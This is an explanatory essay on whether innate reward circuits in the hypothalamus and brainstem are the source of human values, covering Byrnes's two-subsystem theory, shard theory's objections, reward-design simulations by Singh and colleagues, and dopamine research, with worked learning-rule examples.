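# Innate reward circuits and the formation of human values

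## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Innate reward circuits are groups of neurons, such as those behind pain and hunger, that mark an animal's situation as good or bad without the animal having to learn this. Neuroscientists and psychologists study these circuits, and more recently computer scientists have too, borrowing the idea of reward to build machines that learn by trial and error. Researchers disagree about how much these circuits explain human values, meaning the things people care about for their own sake, such as a friend's welfare or justice.

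One answer gives the circuits a decisive role. As an argument it is short:

1. What a learner comes to want depends on its reward function, the rule that turns its present state into a signal of how good or bad things are.
2. Humans inherit most of their reward function.
3. So the human learning process, running with a different reward function, would produce different values.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, argues for this view by comparing humans with squirrels. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* (2026), he proposes that the cortex runs roughly similar learning algorithms in both species, and that they learn such different things mainly because their brains issue different rewards. A human brainstem might reward high social status, and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts in the autumn. Byrnes calls this picture oversimplified. The comparison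 illustrates his argument but doesn't prove it, because squirrels and people also differ in body, upbringing and size of cortex.

In artificial learners, wants depend on reward almost by definition. This is less certain in animals, because some researchers doubt that animals maximise reward at all. The claim about inheritance is more contentious. Defenders of shard theory, for example, hold that a few simple rewards and a lot of social learning are enough to produce human values. If so, the genome need not specify anything as particular as sympathy.

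### Reward signals and the things that cause them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. When it acts, its situation changes and it receives a number called the reward. Psychologists usually use the word for an object, such as the food an experimenter gives a rat. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis call the number a reward signal to distinguish it from the object, and note that the signal for food depends on how full the animal is as well as on the food. Byrnes makes the same distinction in *Social drives 1* (2025). In his usage, cheese is not itself a reward, though eating it will probably cause reward signals in a hungry mouse's brain.

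The distinction matters because a signal the brain computes itself need not track anything the animal eats or touches. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) redraw the usual diagram of an agent and its environment to put the source of reward inside the organism, and conclude that all rewards are internal. The sight of a companion eating could then produce a reward signal as readily as a full stomach, if the brain has a circuit for it.

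Singh and colleagues call a reward primary when evolution has hard-wired it. A secondary, or learned, reward is a stimulus that has become rewarding because it predicts a primary one. For example, tokens become rewarding to a mouse that can exchange them for cheese. It is not always obvious which kind a reward is. Exploration often leads to food, but Barto and colleagues argue that curiosity is not a learned reward, because children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with anything else.

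Friendship raises the same difficulty. A child might value friends only because they predict food and warmth, in which case the attachment should weaken when the predictions fail. Or a friend's company might itself be a primary reward. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats how learned rewards develop from primary ones as an open question. It suggests that the cortex's flexible representations may greatly widen the range of reward functions a brain can learn, including aesthetic preferences picked up from other people. If so, the claim about inheritance should be weakened, because part of an adult's reward function would come from that adult's experience.

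Credit assignment is the process by which a reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it. A value function estimates how much reward will follow, over the long run, from a given situation or action. Sitting in a dentist's chair brings little immediate reward but may still have a high value in this sense. This kind of value is a prediction, which is different from a person's values, but Byrnes connects the two. On his account, when a concept is active just before a reward, credit assignment makes the concept itself seem good as an end, and the person now has a desire. The desire lasts only as long as it matches a real pattern in the reward function.

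### How rewards build a habit

The simplest learning rule stores one number, Q, for each available action. Q is the reward that the agent expects from the action, and after each attempt the agent corrects it:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward received. The learning rate α, a fraction between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, which is positive when the reward is larger than expected. The full Q-learning algorithm that Singh and colleagues used also adds to r a discounted estimate of future rewards, but that term drops out when each choice stands alone. The rule has some biological support. Adam Marblestone notes in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel reward-prediction errors.

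Suppose two learners use this rule, with α = 0.5 and every estimate starting at zero. Each learner repeatedly finds food. If it shares, it eats one portion and a companion eats one. If it keeps the food, it eats 1.3 portions and the companion eats nothing. Learner A gets reward only from its own food, so sharing gives it a reward of 1.0 and keeping gives it 1.3. Learner B gets the same reward from its own food plus 0.5 for each portion the companion eats, so sharing gives it 1.5 and keeping still gives it 1.3. Each learner tries each action three times.

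| Learner and action | Reward r | Q after one try | Q after two | Q after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shares | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| A keeps | 1.3 | 0.650 | 0.975 | 1.138 |
| B shares | 1.5 | 0.750 | 1.125 | 1.313 |
| B keeps | 1.3 | 0.650 | 0.975 | 1.138 |

In the top row, the estimate after one try is 0 + 0.5 × (1.0 − 0) = 0.5, and after two tries it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.75. With more tries, each estimate approaches the corresponding reward. If both learners usually pick the action with the higher estimate, A develops a habit of keeping food and B develops a habit of sharing it.

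Chance can delay this outcome. Suppose A happens to share many times before it ever keeps anything, so that its estimate for sharing is just under 1.0 and its estimate for keeping is still zero. A will go on sharing until it tries keeping at random. Three such attempts raise its estimate for keeping to 1.138, and A switches to keeping. A learner that never acted at random would share indefinitely because of its experience, even though its reward function favours keeping.

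Some changes to the reward function don't change the habit a learner ends up with. If the companion's portion counted for w instead of 0.5, sharing would bring 1 + w, and it would beat keeping only when w exceeded 0.3. A learner with w = 0.2 has a different reward function from A's but ends up with the same habit. Barto and colleagues mention a more general case, in which adding a constant to every reward leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. The argument's conclusion therefore holds only for reward functions that differ enough, and in the right places, to change which option brings more reward. Also, neither learner has any concept of its companion, so B's habit of sharing falls well short of caring about someone.

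### Two sets of simulations

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) studied a richer version of the same situation. One simulated agent, the Possessor, could eat food or pass it to a Partner that had no other way to get any. Each agent's energy was either high or low. It fell from high to low with probability 0.1 per step and recovered when the agent ate. A run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row. The Possessor was rewarded for reducing its "drive", a measure of how far its internal state was from the preferred one. Yoshida and Man varied the drive and the information the Possessor received, and kept the learning algorithm and basic network design fixed.

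The Possessor rarely passed food when its drive depended only on its own energy. Letting it also observe the Partner's energy changed little. Passing became common once Yoshida and Man added the Partner's drive, with a weight of 0.5, to the Possessor's own. A Possessor that had this shared drive and could also observe the Partner's energy timed its help best, passing food more often when the Partner was low on energy.

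The information-only condition is the most instructive because it separates knowing about another's need from having a motive to meet it. Byrnes similarly observes that high-functioning sociopaths can answer questions about honour and justice correctly without feeling motivated by either. His evidence is partly personal acquaintance with a couple of such people, which is weak support. The simulation provides cleaner evidence, but its designers hand-coded the coupling between the agents. It therefore supports the claim that wants depend on reward, but is not evidence about whether humans inherit such a coupling.

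Singh and colleagues explored why evolution would build in a reward for anything other than survival and reproduction. They gave one type of Q-learner 3,240 different reward functions in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised the agent's fitness, a score that stood in for reproductive success. Thirst did not lower fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best reward function in the search penalised thirst, giving a hungry agent −0.05 when it was also thirsty and −0.01 when it was not. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, and functions that made not being thirsty too attractive scored poorly.

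So a good reward function need not resemble what selection favours. Singh and colleagues also hypothesise that the inherited reward function captures what stays constant across environments (here, that water matters), while learning during life captures what varies (where the water is). If this applies to social life, it would be reasonable for a genome to specify some reward for the welfare of companions and for the animal to learn who its companions are. This is an extrapolation, since the grid world contained no companions.

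### Doubts about reward as a description of animals

In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) object that studies of dopamine tend to equate reward, a mathematical quantity, with physical things such as fruit juice. They point out that no organism simply takes in as much juice as it can. They propose that behaviour began as taxis, the movement of simple creatures up or down a chemical gradient, and that brains later came to steer by bodily feeling in a similar way. The psychologist Amitai Shenhav holds a related view, summarised in Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (2026). He thinks people act because they anticipate feeling better or avoiding feeling worse, and that goals emerge from that process. At Shenhav's talk, Rosa Cao asked whether the framework is just reinforcement learning under a different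 name.

The argument about values would hardly change if anticipated feeling replaced reward, because it requires only an inherited system of evaluation that shapes learning, and either could serve as that system. Sennesh and Ramstead trace their version of the system back to very early animals, which is consistent with the claim that it is inherited.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, raise two objections. The first is that a single number cannot represent every biological goal. An animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk below some limit, and its best policy may be to forage half the time, chosen at random. Maximising a single reward never requires such a mixture, because some fixed policy always does at least as well. This counts against a single inherited number, but the argument works equally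 well with several inherited signals. Their second, more fundamental suggestion draws on theories in which patterns of neural activity copy themselves with variation and compete within one brain. They note that such patterns could include reward functions. A reward function that evolved during a single lifetime would not be inherited in the sense the argument requires. Hamidi and Deacon describe their reframing as largely conceptual, so this is a possibility and not yet a finding.

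### What a copy might preserve

The phrase "copying the human learning process" can mean several things. Marblestone lists three ingredients of modern AI: architectures, learning rules and training signals. Experience has to go on the list as well, which gives four things that a copy of a human learner might or might not preserve:

- *Architecture:* the parts of the system and the connections between them. For learners A and B this is just a pair of stored numbers.
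- *Learning rule:* the procedure that changes the system, such as the update for Q.
- *Experience:* the situations the learner meets and the outcomes it observes.
- *Reward function:* the rule that determines how good or bad each outcome is.

A and B have the same architecture and learning rule and start with the same opportunities, but their experiences soon diverge because B's choices lead to well-fed companions and A's do not. So the same upbringing does not guarantee two learners the same experience.

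A copy of an adult, such as a brain emulation, would also carry over the effects of earlier experience. How long they lasted would depend on whether learning continued. Suppose B's estimates have settled at 1.5 for sharing and 1.3 for keeping, and someone then replaces its reward function with A's. The next act of sharing brings a reward of 1.0 and lowers the estimate for sharing to 1.25, below the estimate for keeping. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would take five acts of sharing to fall below that estimate. If learning stopped at the moment of copying, B would continue sharing indefinitely.

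### Where these functions sit in the brain

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns much of what a person knows about the world, including other people. The striatum lies deep beneath the cortex, receives input from it and helps select actions. Dopamine adjusts the connections between the two. The amygdala, a small cluster of nuclei inside each temporal lobe, is involved in emotional learning, including learning what to fear. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones and also influences social behaviour. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and contains circuits for many innate reflexes. It also contains most of the brain's dopamine neurons and the superior colliculus, a visual area that can react to motion or a threat before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

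Byrnes attributes learning to the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and places the inherited sources of reward mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Marblestone finds the theory persuasive but describes it as "far from validated in its details".

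## The view that innate drives are the source of all human values

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues without reservation that all human desires, even compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. He calls the inherited circuits that make up this function innate drives. In his view, if someone finds fairness motivating, some inherited circuit must have contributed to that motivation earlier on. He does not think that the genome contains a concept of justice, or that there is exactly one drive for each English word such as "altruism" or "guilt".

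### Why evolution would build in drives

The idea that everything an animal wants comes from a few drives is older than reinforcement learning. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation comes either from bodily needs, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, or from learned rewards based on those needs. Experiments on exploration gave evidence against this theory. Singh, Lewis and colleagues recount in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that hungry rats sometimes explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and that rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. A learned reward stops motivating an animal if what it predicts no longer follows, but the chance to explore kept motivating animals even when no other reward followed. Most psychologists concluded that exploration is rewarding in its own right.

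This rescues Hull's scheme by lengthening the list of drives, which carries a risk. If theorists can add a drive for anything people turn out to care about, no observation could ever count against the theory. It needs some independent account of which drives to expect, and Singh and colleagues offer part of one. They define the best reward function for a given learner as

r* = argmax E[fitness | learner trained on r]

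Here "argmax" means the reward function r that makes the quantity after it as large as possible, and E means an average. A reward function's score is the average fitness of a learner over many lifetimes, each spent learning with r as the reward in an environment drawn at random from those the learner's kind might meet. The argument requires only that evolution favour reward functions with higher scores, not that it find r* itself.

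By definition, r* is the best of the candidate reward functions. One candidate rewards only fitness, so r* does at least as well as that one. It can do better because learners are ignorant and their lives are short. Singh and colleagues cite two economists, Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do best to want only descendants, but that an agent without that understanding does better if it also wants food and sex.

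One of the simulations shows how large the advantage can be. A simulated bird lives on a small grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird cannot see it from anywhere else. Once the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps. The bird plans its moves using a model of its surroundings that it learns as it goes. The model is faulty, because it ignores where the bird has recently been and so predicts worms in places where the bird found them before. Singh and colleagues searched reward functions of the form

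reward = b × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + k × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last made the same move in the same situation. The second term rewards novelty. It is zero for a move the bird made one step ago and 0.9k for one it last made ten steps ago.

| Reward function | Weight on eating, b | Weight on novelty, k | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
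| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that got reward only from eating became stuck in most runs. The bird with no reward moved at random and came across some worms that way. The best reward function made the bird search the corridors systematically. It gives about 0.89 for novelty to a move last made ten steps ago and adds only 0.147 for eating, even though only eating raises fitness.

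Another simulation produced something like play. Food was hidden in boxes, but in one version there was none for the first 10,000 of an agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised a hungry agent less when a box was half open (−0.01) than when it was not (−0.05). Agents with this reward function learned to open boxes while there was nothing to eat, and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared. So an inherited drive can be useful even if its benefit comes half a lifetime later.

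These results can't show which rewards humans have, because the designers chose the candidates. The formula also holds the learner fixed, whereas evolution can change the learner too, for example by giving an animal inborn estimates of which actions are good. Singh and colleagues point out that learning eventually erases such estimates. Under the simple update rule for Q with a learning rate of 0.5, an inborn estimate of 1 for an action that brings no reward falls to 0.125 after three tries. An inherited reward has a more lasting effect because the animal receives it every time. This is a good reason to expect evolution to work through rewards in animals that learn all their lives, provided that the relevant estimates can still change.

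### From many cost functions to two subsystems

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, applied a similar idea to the anatomy of the brain. Engineers train a neural network by reducing a cost function, a measure of how badly the network is doing. Marblestone and colleagues proposed that the brain similarly reduces many cost functions, which differ between regions and change as a child develops. They argue that nothing would direct a general-purpose learner, however powerful, to learn the particular things an animal needs in the order it needs them. A duckling, for instance, inherits a procedure for memorising what its parent looks like and then using that memory to set targets that help it learn to forage.

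This version is looser than the one Byrnes later defended. Marblestone and colleagues thought that both genes and learning specify the circuits that compute cost functions, and that a brain region might generate its own cost functions. They cited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's idea that children take on goals as well as skills from the people they are attached to, through emotions such as pride and shame. They also thought that, besides cost functions, the brain would need specialised structures for jobs such as storing memories and routing information.

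In his series, first published in 2022, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which does not. Learning from scratch means starting without stored knowledge of the world. He thinks the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala, hippocampus and cerebellum. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Other scientists dispute that the cortex learns from scratch.

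In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the part of a company's software that implements specific requirements, such as which form to attach to a tax return from California. The biological equivalents are rules such as "when cold, get goosebumps". One rule can have several effects. When an animal is underfed, its steering subsystem produces a feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food and reduces fertility and growth. Some rules bypass learning. Mice appear to have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to a circuit for running away, which is useful because a mouse may not survive long enough to learn from a mistake.

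The division resembles the "triune brain", a theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. It described a reptilian brain at the base, a limbic system around it and a neocortex on the outside, each of which evolved later than the one beneath it. Biologists have rejected this history, since the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. Byrnes agrees with them, and thinks that early vertebrates had simple versions of both subsystems, which have expanded since. MacLean grouped the hypothalamus with the amygdala and hippocampus, whereas Byrnes groups it with the brainstem and assigns the other two to the learning subsystem.

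The genome specifies the learning subsystem's algorithms and general layout, so it too is innate in one sense, and the steering subsystem can change during life. The division between them is therefore not one between nature and nurture. Byrnes distinguishes between plasticity, which covers any lasting change in the brain, and learning from scratch. A steering circuit might keep a running tally, much as a video game tracks a player's health without learning anything about the world. An adult's desire for something specific, such as getting out of debt, needs both a drive and a learned concept of debt.

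Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, defend a related position that gives history more weight. They divide human values into three components: values that humans share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. They suggest that many of the things people call values come from the combination of these components. Byrnes could accept this, since a drive can be necessary for a value without determining its content. But the more cognition and culture contribute, the less we could learn from a list of drives about what people end up caring about.

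By 2025 Marblestone had largely adopted Byrnes's division. He told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that AI researchers had neglected the kind of detailed cost functions that evolution may have produced. He called this a "personal hunch" and said it is hard to name the exact next experiment that would test Byrnes's synthesis.

### How a drive could lead to a concern for fairness

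Credit assignment supplies the link between a drive and a "higher" motive. Suppose that a child has an inherited circuit that issues a reward of 1 when a friend smiles. The child thinks "it would be fair to share", shares a toy, and the friend smiles. Let V be the estimated value of each step. A standard learning rule updates it as follows:

V ← V + α(r + V′ − V)

V′ is the estimated value of the next step, and r is any reward that arrives in between. In this example, α = 0.5, all the estimates start at zero, and the same sequence happens three times.

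| Step | V after one episode | V after two | V after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of fairness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sharing | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

Reward never directly follows the thought of fairness. The thought gains value because it leads to sharing, which has already gained value from the smile. With more episodes, the estimated values of both approach 1. In Byrnes's account, the child now finds fairness appealing in itself, without having to calculate that it will produce smiles.

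If the smiles stop, the same rule eventually returns both values to zero. This can be tested, since many people stay committed to fairness for years when it brings them nothing. Byrnes can reply that rewards in the brain depend on thoughts as well as events, so imagining a friend's approval might sustain the reward. This is plausible, but it means that behaviour alone can't settle the question and someone would have to find the circuit.

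A learned value can also diverge from the drive that produced it. According to *Reward Function Design*, training shapes a learner's value function into an approximation of its reward function, but the two differ in situations unlike those it has learned from. A child who learned about fairness among friends might apply it to strangers whose smiles would bring no reward. On this account, innate drives could give rise to a moral concern without determining how far it extends.

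Byrnes argues that a hunger striker's wish to eat and wish for freedom both come from innate drives, and that the two compete. Many people find it more natural to place noble aims in the cortex and crude urges lower down. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and writer on neuroscience, describes "we" as an intelligent model in the neocortex, trapped in a body largely controlled by the old brain, an "ignorant brute". Byrnes replies that Hawkins also says this model has no goals or values, in which case a self that consisted of it couldn't hope for a better future. Byrnes still has to explain why people make plans and vows in support of freedom far more often than in support of eating. He says that thinking about oneself tends to bring to mind how one looks to others, which engages social drives such as pride. This explanation assumes that social drives exist, so it can't also be evidence for them.

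### Three arguments for the view

Byrnes argues from the example of MuZero, a Google DeepMind AI program that learned to play Go, chess and video games. If its reward were always zero, he says, it would produce random outputs forever and would never start fighting for justice. The update rule for Q supports this, because when r = 0 each update multiplies the old estimate by 1 − α, so any preference the learner started with shrinks towards zero. The unrewarded bird in the foraging simulation wandered at random for a similar reason.

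This shows that such a learner needs some reward, but not that it needs a social one. The most successful bird developed a complicated search strategy from rewards for eating and novelty alone. Defenders of shard theory can therefore accept the argument and still hold that food, warmth, curiosity and a human upbringing are enough to produce a concern for justice. The argument is also limited to systems that learn from reward. Language models acquire most of their abilities by imitating human text, and Byrnes accepts that this can make them follow instructions in a common-sense way. He thinks no living thing learns quite as these models do, not even children who copy their parents.

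Studies of rodents provide more direct evidence. Byrnes notes that researchers have had as much success finding small groups of hypothalamic cells that control parenting and sociability as finding groups that control aggression. He expects the same to hold in humans. These findings count against the idea that the hypothalamus produces only selfish urges. However, a circuit that makes a mouse care for pups need not produce a reward that could teach the mouse to value anything else. Parenting in mice is also very different from justice in humans, and finding social circuits in the hypothalamus doesn't rule out others in the cortex.

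Byrnes's philosophical argument relies on Hume's law, the principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. He argues that without the steering subsystem, the cortex could only build a predictive model of the world, and that the facts in such a model do not yield a motive on their own. He acknowledges that some philosophers reject Hume's law. A more serious difficulty is that the law concerns logic, whereas the origin of a motive is a question of cause and effect. A blow to the head can change what someone wants without implying anything about what they ought to want. Similarly, a circuit in the cortex could turn a prediction into an action even if no "ought" follows logically from the prediction.

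The argument works better as a question about where reasons stop. Byrnes imagines telling someone that they ought to put pebbles in their ears. They ask why, and the only answer is that their ears have no pebbles in them. The conversation will never persuade them unless it reaches something they already find motivating. That seems right, but the stopping point need not be innate. In the example of the child and the toy, the idea of fairness became appealing in itself through learning, so the child's reasons could stop there. Byrnes needs the further claim that every such stopping point has an inherited reward somewhere in its history. Philosophy can't establish that claim, because it is about how brains develop.

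### Curiosity, chosen goals and dopamine

Curiosity is hard to place anatomically. Byrnes lists it, with a question mark, among the drives that may be in the steering subsystem. The experiments on exploration suggest that it is inborn, but they do not show where the brain computes it. To recognise something as new, a brain has to compare it with what it remembers, and on Byrnes's account the memories are mostly in the learning subsystem. Similarly, the simulated bird's rule for rewarding novelty was fixed from the start, but the number c came from a record of the bird's past.

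The cortex might therefore signal that something is new while a lower circuit turns that signal into reward, which would fit Byrnes's view. Or the cortex might do both using an inherited rule, as Marblestone and colleagues' idea of locally generated cost functions would allow. Byrnes would then be wrong that all motivation comes from the steering subsystem with "no exceptions". The broader claim that humans inherit their reward function would still hold, but a complete map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would leave out part of that function.

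Goals raise a deeper problem, because people seem able to make almost anything rewarding by deciding to pursue it. Samuel McDougle and colleagues tested this in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (2022). Volunteers learned to make choices either from a familiar kind of reward, such as points, or from abstract pictures that the experimenters had designated as goals. The volunteers had never seen the pictures before, so they had not learned to associate them with anything pleasant. They still learned from the pictures, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in dopamine-rich areas. The scans also suggested that the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-control, helps shape those signals. In *A Goal-Centric Outlook on Learning* (2023), Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins review related findings and argue that setting a goal changes what counts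 as a reward. If so, a theory of learning would also have to explain how people choose their goals.

A defender of innate drives might answer that the volunteers wanted to do well or to please the experimenters, and that this wish came from an inherited drive. The experimenters set the goals, so the result is not direct evidence about goals that people choose for themselves. A defender could also point to songbirds. As Marblestone describes in Asterisk, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The bird inherits the rule "match the song you learned" but gets the song itself from experience. Humans could similarly inherit a reward for reaching whatever goal they have adopted.

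The songbird answer keeps the reward function innate, but it leaves the theory explaining less. A general reward for reaching goals would favour a cruel goal as much as a kind one. If much of human motivation worked like this, people with the same inherited reward function could end up with almost any values, and how they acquired their goals would explain the differences. Byrnes's view is substantive only if inherited drives also influence which goals people adopt, as he thinks social drives do.

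The dispute over dopamine concerns the learning process. On the standard theory, dopamine carries a reward-prediction error, the same quantity as r − Q in the simple rule. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged this in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations* (2022). They gave mice sugar water at unpredictable times and found that the dopamine response to it grew with experience, which the standard theory does not predict. They proposed that dopamine helps an animal look back from a meaningful event and learn what caused it. Something must still mark sugar as meaningful, and an inherited circuit could do that. But if they are right, the account of how fairness acquires its value would need a different learning rule.

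Other results suggest that dopamine carries more than one kind of teaching signal. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre. This fits well with Byrnes's theory, in which the steering subsystem sends out hundreds or thousands of different signals. His theory also requires an overall evaluation of each thought, so that a person can weigh hunger against fairness. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, reports growing support for the idea that valence, the felt goodness or badness of a mental state, serves as a common currency for intuitive decisions. This could be true even if no single group of dopamine neurons carried that currency.

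A learning signal that does not depend on reward would be harder for this view to explain. In *Dopaminergic Action Prediction Errors Serve as a Value-Free Teaching Signal* (2025), Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to respond to different sounds. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum tracked how unexpected the animal's own action was and strengthened associations between sounds and actions that the mouse had repeated, whether or not they had been rewarded. This signal could not support reward-guided learning by itself, but it worked alongside the ordinary reward signal and made established associations more stable. If something similar happens in people, a habit of acting fairly might begin with an innate reward and continue through repetition after the reward has stopped.

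## How inherited circuits could respond to learned ideas about other people

In the example of the child and the toy, an inherited circuit issued a reward when a friend smiled. A smile is visible, so a fixed circuit could plausibly detect one. Many other things that affect people emotionally have no fixed look or sound. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes (2022) describes an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks the listener is stupid. The remark hurts, but the listener can only understand it by using learned knowledge of English, politics and Rita. If an inherited circuit produces the hurt, something must connect that circuit to the pattern of brain activity that represents the insult.

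Byrnes calls this a symbol-grounding problem, in which the symbols are learned concepts and grounding them means linking them to suitable innate reactions. The genome can't wire the neurons that represent Rita's remark to the right circuit in advance, because experience determines which neurons those will be. If the brain learns the connection instead, it needs a signal that indicates when a reaction was appropriate, and a theory has to explain where that signal comes from.

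In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes describes a person's knowledge as a large, unlabeled data structure, which makes it hard to explain how inherited circuits could respond to particular ideas. The general layout of the cortex helps a little, since sights and sounds arrive in predictable regions. But learning that Xiu finds someone attractive and learning that Fang does involve the same kinds of data, and may produce very different feelings. Byrnes acknowledges that the problem might have no solution, and that he would then have to abandon the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

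### Why the genome cannot look up a concept

In 2022, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who helped develop shard theory, compared the genome to an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. The engineer expects the system to learn a concept of a tree, but can't know before training which of the network's internal numbers will encode it. So the engineer can't write a program in advance that will reliably read off the system's estimate of how many trees there are.

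Turner argued that a concept such as death also probably won't form at a predictable place in the brain, so the genome can't specify a circuit that activates only when a person thinks about death. It therefore can't make people afraid of death by attaching fear directly to the idea. The same reasoning applies to thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or another person's higher status.

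The senses are an exception. The genome largely determines where nerve cells from the eye enter the brain, so an inherited circuit could detect a cute face and trigger a reward. Turner accepts this, and concludes that the inherited machinery must be fairly simple and that people's more abstract values develop from it indirectly.

Turner uses the case of people blind from birth to argue against the idea that learned concepts always form in roughly the same place, where an inherited circuit could connect to them. Their cortex is organized very differently from that of sighted people, so a circuit wired to the place where sighted people represent the concept of a person would miss it. If caring about others depended on that circuit, people blind from birth would not care about others, but they do.

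The genome cannot specify a fixed address for a learned concept, but it might supply a way to search for one. Suppose it encoded ten rough images of trees. Once the brain had learned about the world, some mechanism could find the neuron that responded most strongly to all ten. The images would only have to single out one of the concepts the brain already had, not define a tree. Death might be identifiable in the same way, as the thing that follows grave illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. Those hints would work even in a culture that believed in ghosts, as long as people expected a dead lion to be harmless.

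Turner replied that illness and loss of power are also learned concepts, so the genome would first need a way to locate them. He thought it unlikely that the genome can access such concepts, and over several revisions put the chance between 3% and 8%. His reply is strong against the example of death but weaker against the example of trees, because the eyes can supply an image without prior learning. A search by example can therefore start only from sights, sounds, smells and bodily sensations.

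Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling imprints on a conspicuous object, memorising it and afterwards following it around. The object is nearly always the gosling's mother, but goslings have also imprinted on boots and boxes. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector in the midbrain responds to anything vaguely mother-like and trains a second circuit to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing. When the imprinting period ends, the training stops and the second circuit keeps what it has learned. The genome specifies this circuit's output connection, so other innate circuits can use its signal even though what it recognises is learned. Byrnes calls this a plausible sketch and says he has not read the research on imprinting deeply.

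Turner does not object to mechanisms of this kind, since they begin with the senses. Critics of his argument added that the senses include those that monitor the body. Circuits that regulate hunger, heart rate and alarm evolved long before the cortex. The cortex learns to predict what these circuits will do, so the idea of an armed stranger becomes associated with a racing heart without any circuit having to identify the idea. Byrnes's proposal relies heavily on this process.

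### From seeing a spider to thinking of one

The proposal combines innate detectors, predictors that learn, control over attention and learning, and a brief readout of another person's feelings. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes regards the detectors and predictors as "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about the attention control and the readout. He calls the particular social circuits he builds from these parts "much more new and speculative" and oversimplified at best.

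The detectors are simple tests that the brainstem runs on incoming sights, sounds and smells. One might respond to a small shape that skitters like a spider. It would also respond to a centipede, and it would miss a spider that sat still. Even this case is open to dispute, because some research suggests that people inherit only a tendency to notice spider-like shapes, which makes a fear of spiders easier to learn.

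Byrnes thinks that other detectors respond to members of one's own species. In humans these would pick up faces, voices and the way people walk. He points out that almost all animals have innate behaviour that they direct only at their own kind, such as mating, fighting and parenting. This is good evidence that animals have detectors of some sort. Byrnes also proposes that all the human detectors trigger the same quick, involuntary shift of attention, which he calls the social attention reflex. The animal behaviour is much weaker evidence for this, and nobody has found the cells that would produce the reflex.

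People feel uneasy when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, which a detector can't explain. Byrnes explains it with the short-term predictor, a circuit that learns which thoughts come just before an innate reaction. It takes current cortical activity as input and predicts the reaction. The difference between the prediction and the actual reaction then adjusts the predictor's connections. After enough encounters with spiders, the word "spider", a cobweb or a certain corner of the basement will all produce some output, which can set off the innate reaction even when there is no spider in sight.

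This is a working version of the search by example. Each real spider is an example, and the predictor finds whichever learned concepts tend to be active when a spider appears. The genome only has to specify the detector, the reaction and the learning rule.

The search is imprecise. If a spider lands on an exercise bike in a dark basement, the predictor should strengthen its response to spiders but also, slightly, to the bike, the basement and the darkness. Byrnes accepts this but thinks the unease left by one incident would be too faint to notice around other bikes. He expects that repeated incidents with different bikes would make it noticeable and that many uneventful encounters would erase it.

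It matters that this learning happens before the reward as well as after it. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes imagines an animal that gets a negative reward only when it sees a spider. The animal would feel better as soon as it closed its eyes, and through credit assignment it would learn to deal with spiders by not looking at them. A predictor prevents this by keeping the alarm going for as long as the animal believes the spider is there. Similarly, a friend's suffering can remain distressing after the friend has left the room.

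### Keeping other people's feelings apart from one's own

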